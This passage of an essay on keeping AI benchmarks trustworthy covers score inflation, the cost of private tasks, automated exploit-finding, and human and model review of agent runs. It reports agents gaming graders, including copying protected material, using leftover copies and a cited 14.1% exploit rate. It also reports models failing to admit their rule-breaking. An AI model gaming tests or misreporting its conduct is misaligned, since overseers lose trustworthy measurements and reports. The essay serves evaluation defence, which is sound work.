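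The adapted setup is a borderline case. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories, and it raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same kind of change raised an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The underlying model had not improved. But OpenAI disclosed the change and uses both settings in the products it sells, so the higher score is arguably closer to what customers get. If a developer turned on a feature only for the test, the gain would be an exploit. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which seems better than trying to decide which one is correct.

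Keeping games hidden doesn't rule out narrow preparation. A company could train a model on thousands of games that resemble the public ones, and the model might improve on the hidden games without improving much at anything else. ARC Prize says the result is not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

Whatever the cause, the test is becoming less able to distinguish the best systems. When ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup. On the adapted setup they all fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

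Old scores are misleading after an exploit, and their owner should correct or withdraw them. If the cause was real progress, the scores are still true and people can keep using them to compare older or weaker models. Both cases require a harder test, but only an exploit requires an investigation. Benchmarks are sometimes retired for other reasons. The blog moogician reports that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, after finding faulty tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited.

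### The price of fresh questions

An owner can reduce exploits by testing models on new, private tasks. As a rough guide to the expense, Barber and Denain report that practice tasks for training usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. At those prices, a hundred tasks would cost $20,000 to $200,000, and replacing them every quarter would cost $80,000 to $800,000 a year. A private test needs exclusive tasks, so the bill could be several times higher if those prices are for tasks that a vendor also sells to others.

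Checking that people can do the tasks adds to the cost. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid them $115 a session plus $5 for each game they completed. That comes to about $80,000 if each person attended one session and completed nine games. Running Astra on the standard setup cost another $26,000. These sums are small for a large AI company but not for a university group.

Private questions also don't stay private for long. A question for a commercial model normally goes to its developer's servers, and Singh and colleagues point out that developers who connect their models to Arena through their own servers can collect every question those models receive. A test's owner could ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions, use each set only once, or run the model on the owner's own computers if the developer agrees. Keeping questions secret, like keeping a scoring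 rule secret, mostly delays people who are determined to learn what is on the test.

It also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. An audit described in *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and many might have gone unnoticed if nobody outside the project could inspect the tasks. ARC Prize has an independent academic panel audit its testing, which is a reasonable compromise. The panel's independence is important because five AI companies sponsor the benchmark.

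### Renewal on a schedule

Frequent repairs reduce the harm only if they arrive before most operators have adopted the next exploit. Automated tools could make such frequent repairs practical. Wang, Li and colleagues used BenchJack to attack four benchmarks, repaired the flaws it found and repeated the process. The share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and reached zero on two of the benchmarks within three rounds. However, they had chosen benchmarks without fatal design flaws, and another attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed.

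A repair can also close one route and leave another open. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, a patch blocked the recorded exploit, but a copy of the protected material remained elsewhere. Replaying the old exploit suggested that the repair had worked, but in fresh attempts one of seven agents found the copy. After the researchers removed it, no agent in a new set of attempts reached the material. Owners therefore have to pay for new test runs after each repair, and a few clean runs don't prove that no route is left.

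Repairing a test also changes what its score measures. In another case, three models had copied a published description of a robot instead of reconstructing it themselves. Cutting off internet access stopped this, but only one of nine new attempts succeeded. A lower average after the repair would reflect a harder task as well as the missing shortcut. Hamin and Edelman describe similar decisions at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline but allows some internet access in cybersecurity tests, where people doing the real work would need it. An offline test is harder to exploit, but it can underestimate what a model could do for a user.

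When owners fix a benchmark, they can limit the loss of comparability by running some older models on both versions. After Terminal-Bench's owners fixed its 28 defective tasks, scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. The agents' order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958), so comparisons within either version would have been roughly right. But someone comparing a new score with an old one could mistake the repair for up to 12 points of progress.

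Changing a leaderboard's rules may be cheaper than writing new questions. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result, including those from private tests, and suggest limiting each company to three private versions at a time. Publishing everything would remove the advantage of privately choosing the best result, though companies might test less if every weak prototype became public. LMArena instead planned that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, its score would be marked provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. This addresses the luck that comes from testing very many versions, but a company that tests exactly ten avoids the label and still gets about three-quarters of the gain from luck that it would get by testing 27.

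### People reading samples

Human readers can notice exploits that the grader's designer didn't foresee. If a share h of the runs contains an exploit, the chance of finding at least one in n randomly chosen runs is:

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

At GPT-5.4's exploit rate of 14.1%, reading 20 runs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit. At a rate of 1%, the same chance requires reading about 300. These figures assume that the reader recognises every exploit, which is optimistic. In Luo and colleagues' study, two researchers independently labelled 39 passing runs and disagreed on five of them about whether the pass was earned.

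CAISI uses several language models to flag suspicious runs, which people then check. The models made fewer mistakes when they had the intended solutions, but distributing solutions with a benchmark makes a leak more likely. A language-model reviewer may share weaknesses with the model it reviews, so people should also read some unflagged runs.

AISI manually reviews records for all the capability tests it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected exploit has inflated those results. It also says that the reviews delay the results, and this delay can matter more than the reviewers' wages. If a company plans to release a model in two weeks, a review that takes three can't inform the decision. Asking the model about its own conduct is quick but unreliable. Models in AISI's tests described their own rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning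 often didn't mention it.

### A measure nobody is rewarded on

The audit tests that Koretz uses in schools have a direct equivalent in AI. An owner can keep a second set of tasks that measures the same ability, and give nobody a prize, a ranking or a contract for doing well on it. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* compares models in a similar way. With B for the benchmark score and H for the score on matched held-out questions:

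inflation = (B − H) after extra training − (B − H) without it

Suppose a model scores 60% on both a benchmark and another set of questions. After training on questions that resemble the benchmark, it scores 80% on the benchmark and 65% on the other set. Inflation accounts for 15 of the 20 points gained on the benchmark, and the other five are probably real improvement.

Comparing automated scores with a separate check of a small sample can detect an exploit that nobody has identified, which a list of known tricks can't do. A company that buys labelled data can have experts secretly relabel a small sample, without using the results to set contractors' pay. A regulator can inspect a few companies in person and compare what it finds with their scores from the compliance software.

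The second set has to match the first closely, or the gap will measure a difference in content, which was one of Phelps's objections to the school study. The owner also needs enough questions in both sets, because with 100 in each, a gap of several points can easily be chance. The hardest part is making sure developers aren't rewarded for their scores on the second set. If the owner publishes each company's score on that set, journalists will rank the companies and developers will prepare for it. Publishing only the average gap, or waiting to publish scores until the models are off the market, would reduce that pressure, but then customers choosing a model today wouldn't know which developer's scores to discount.
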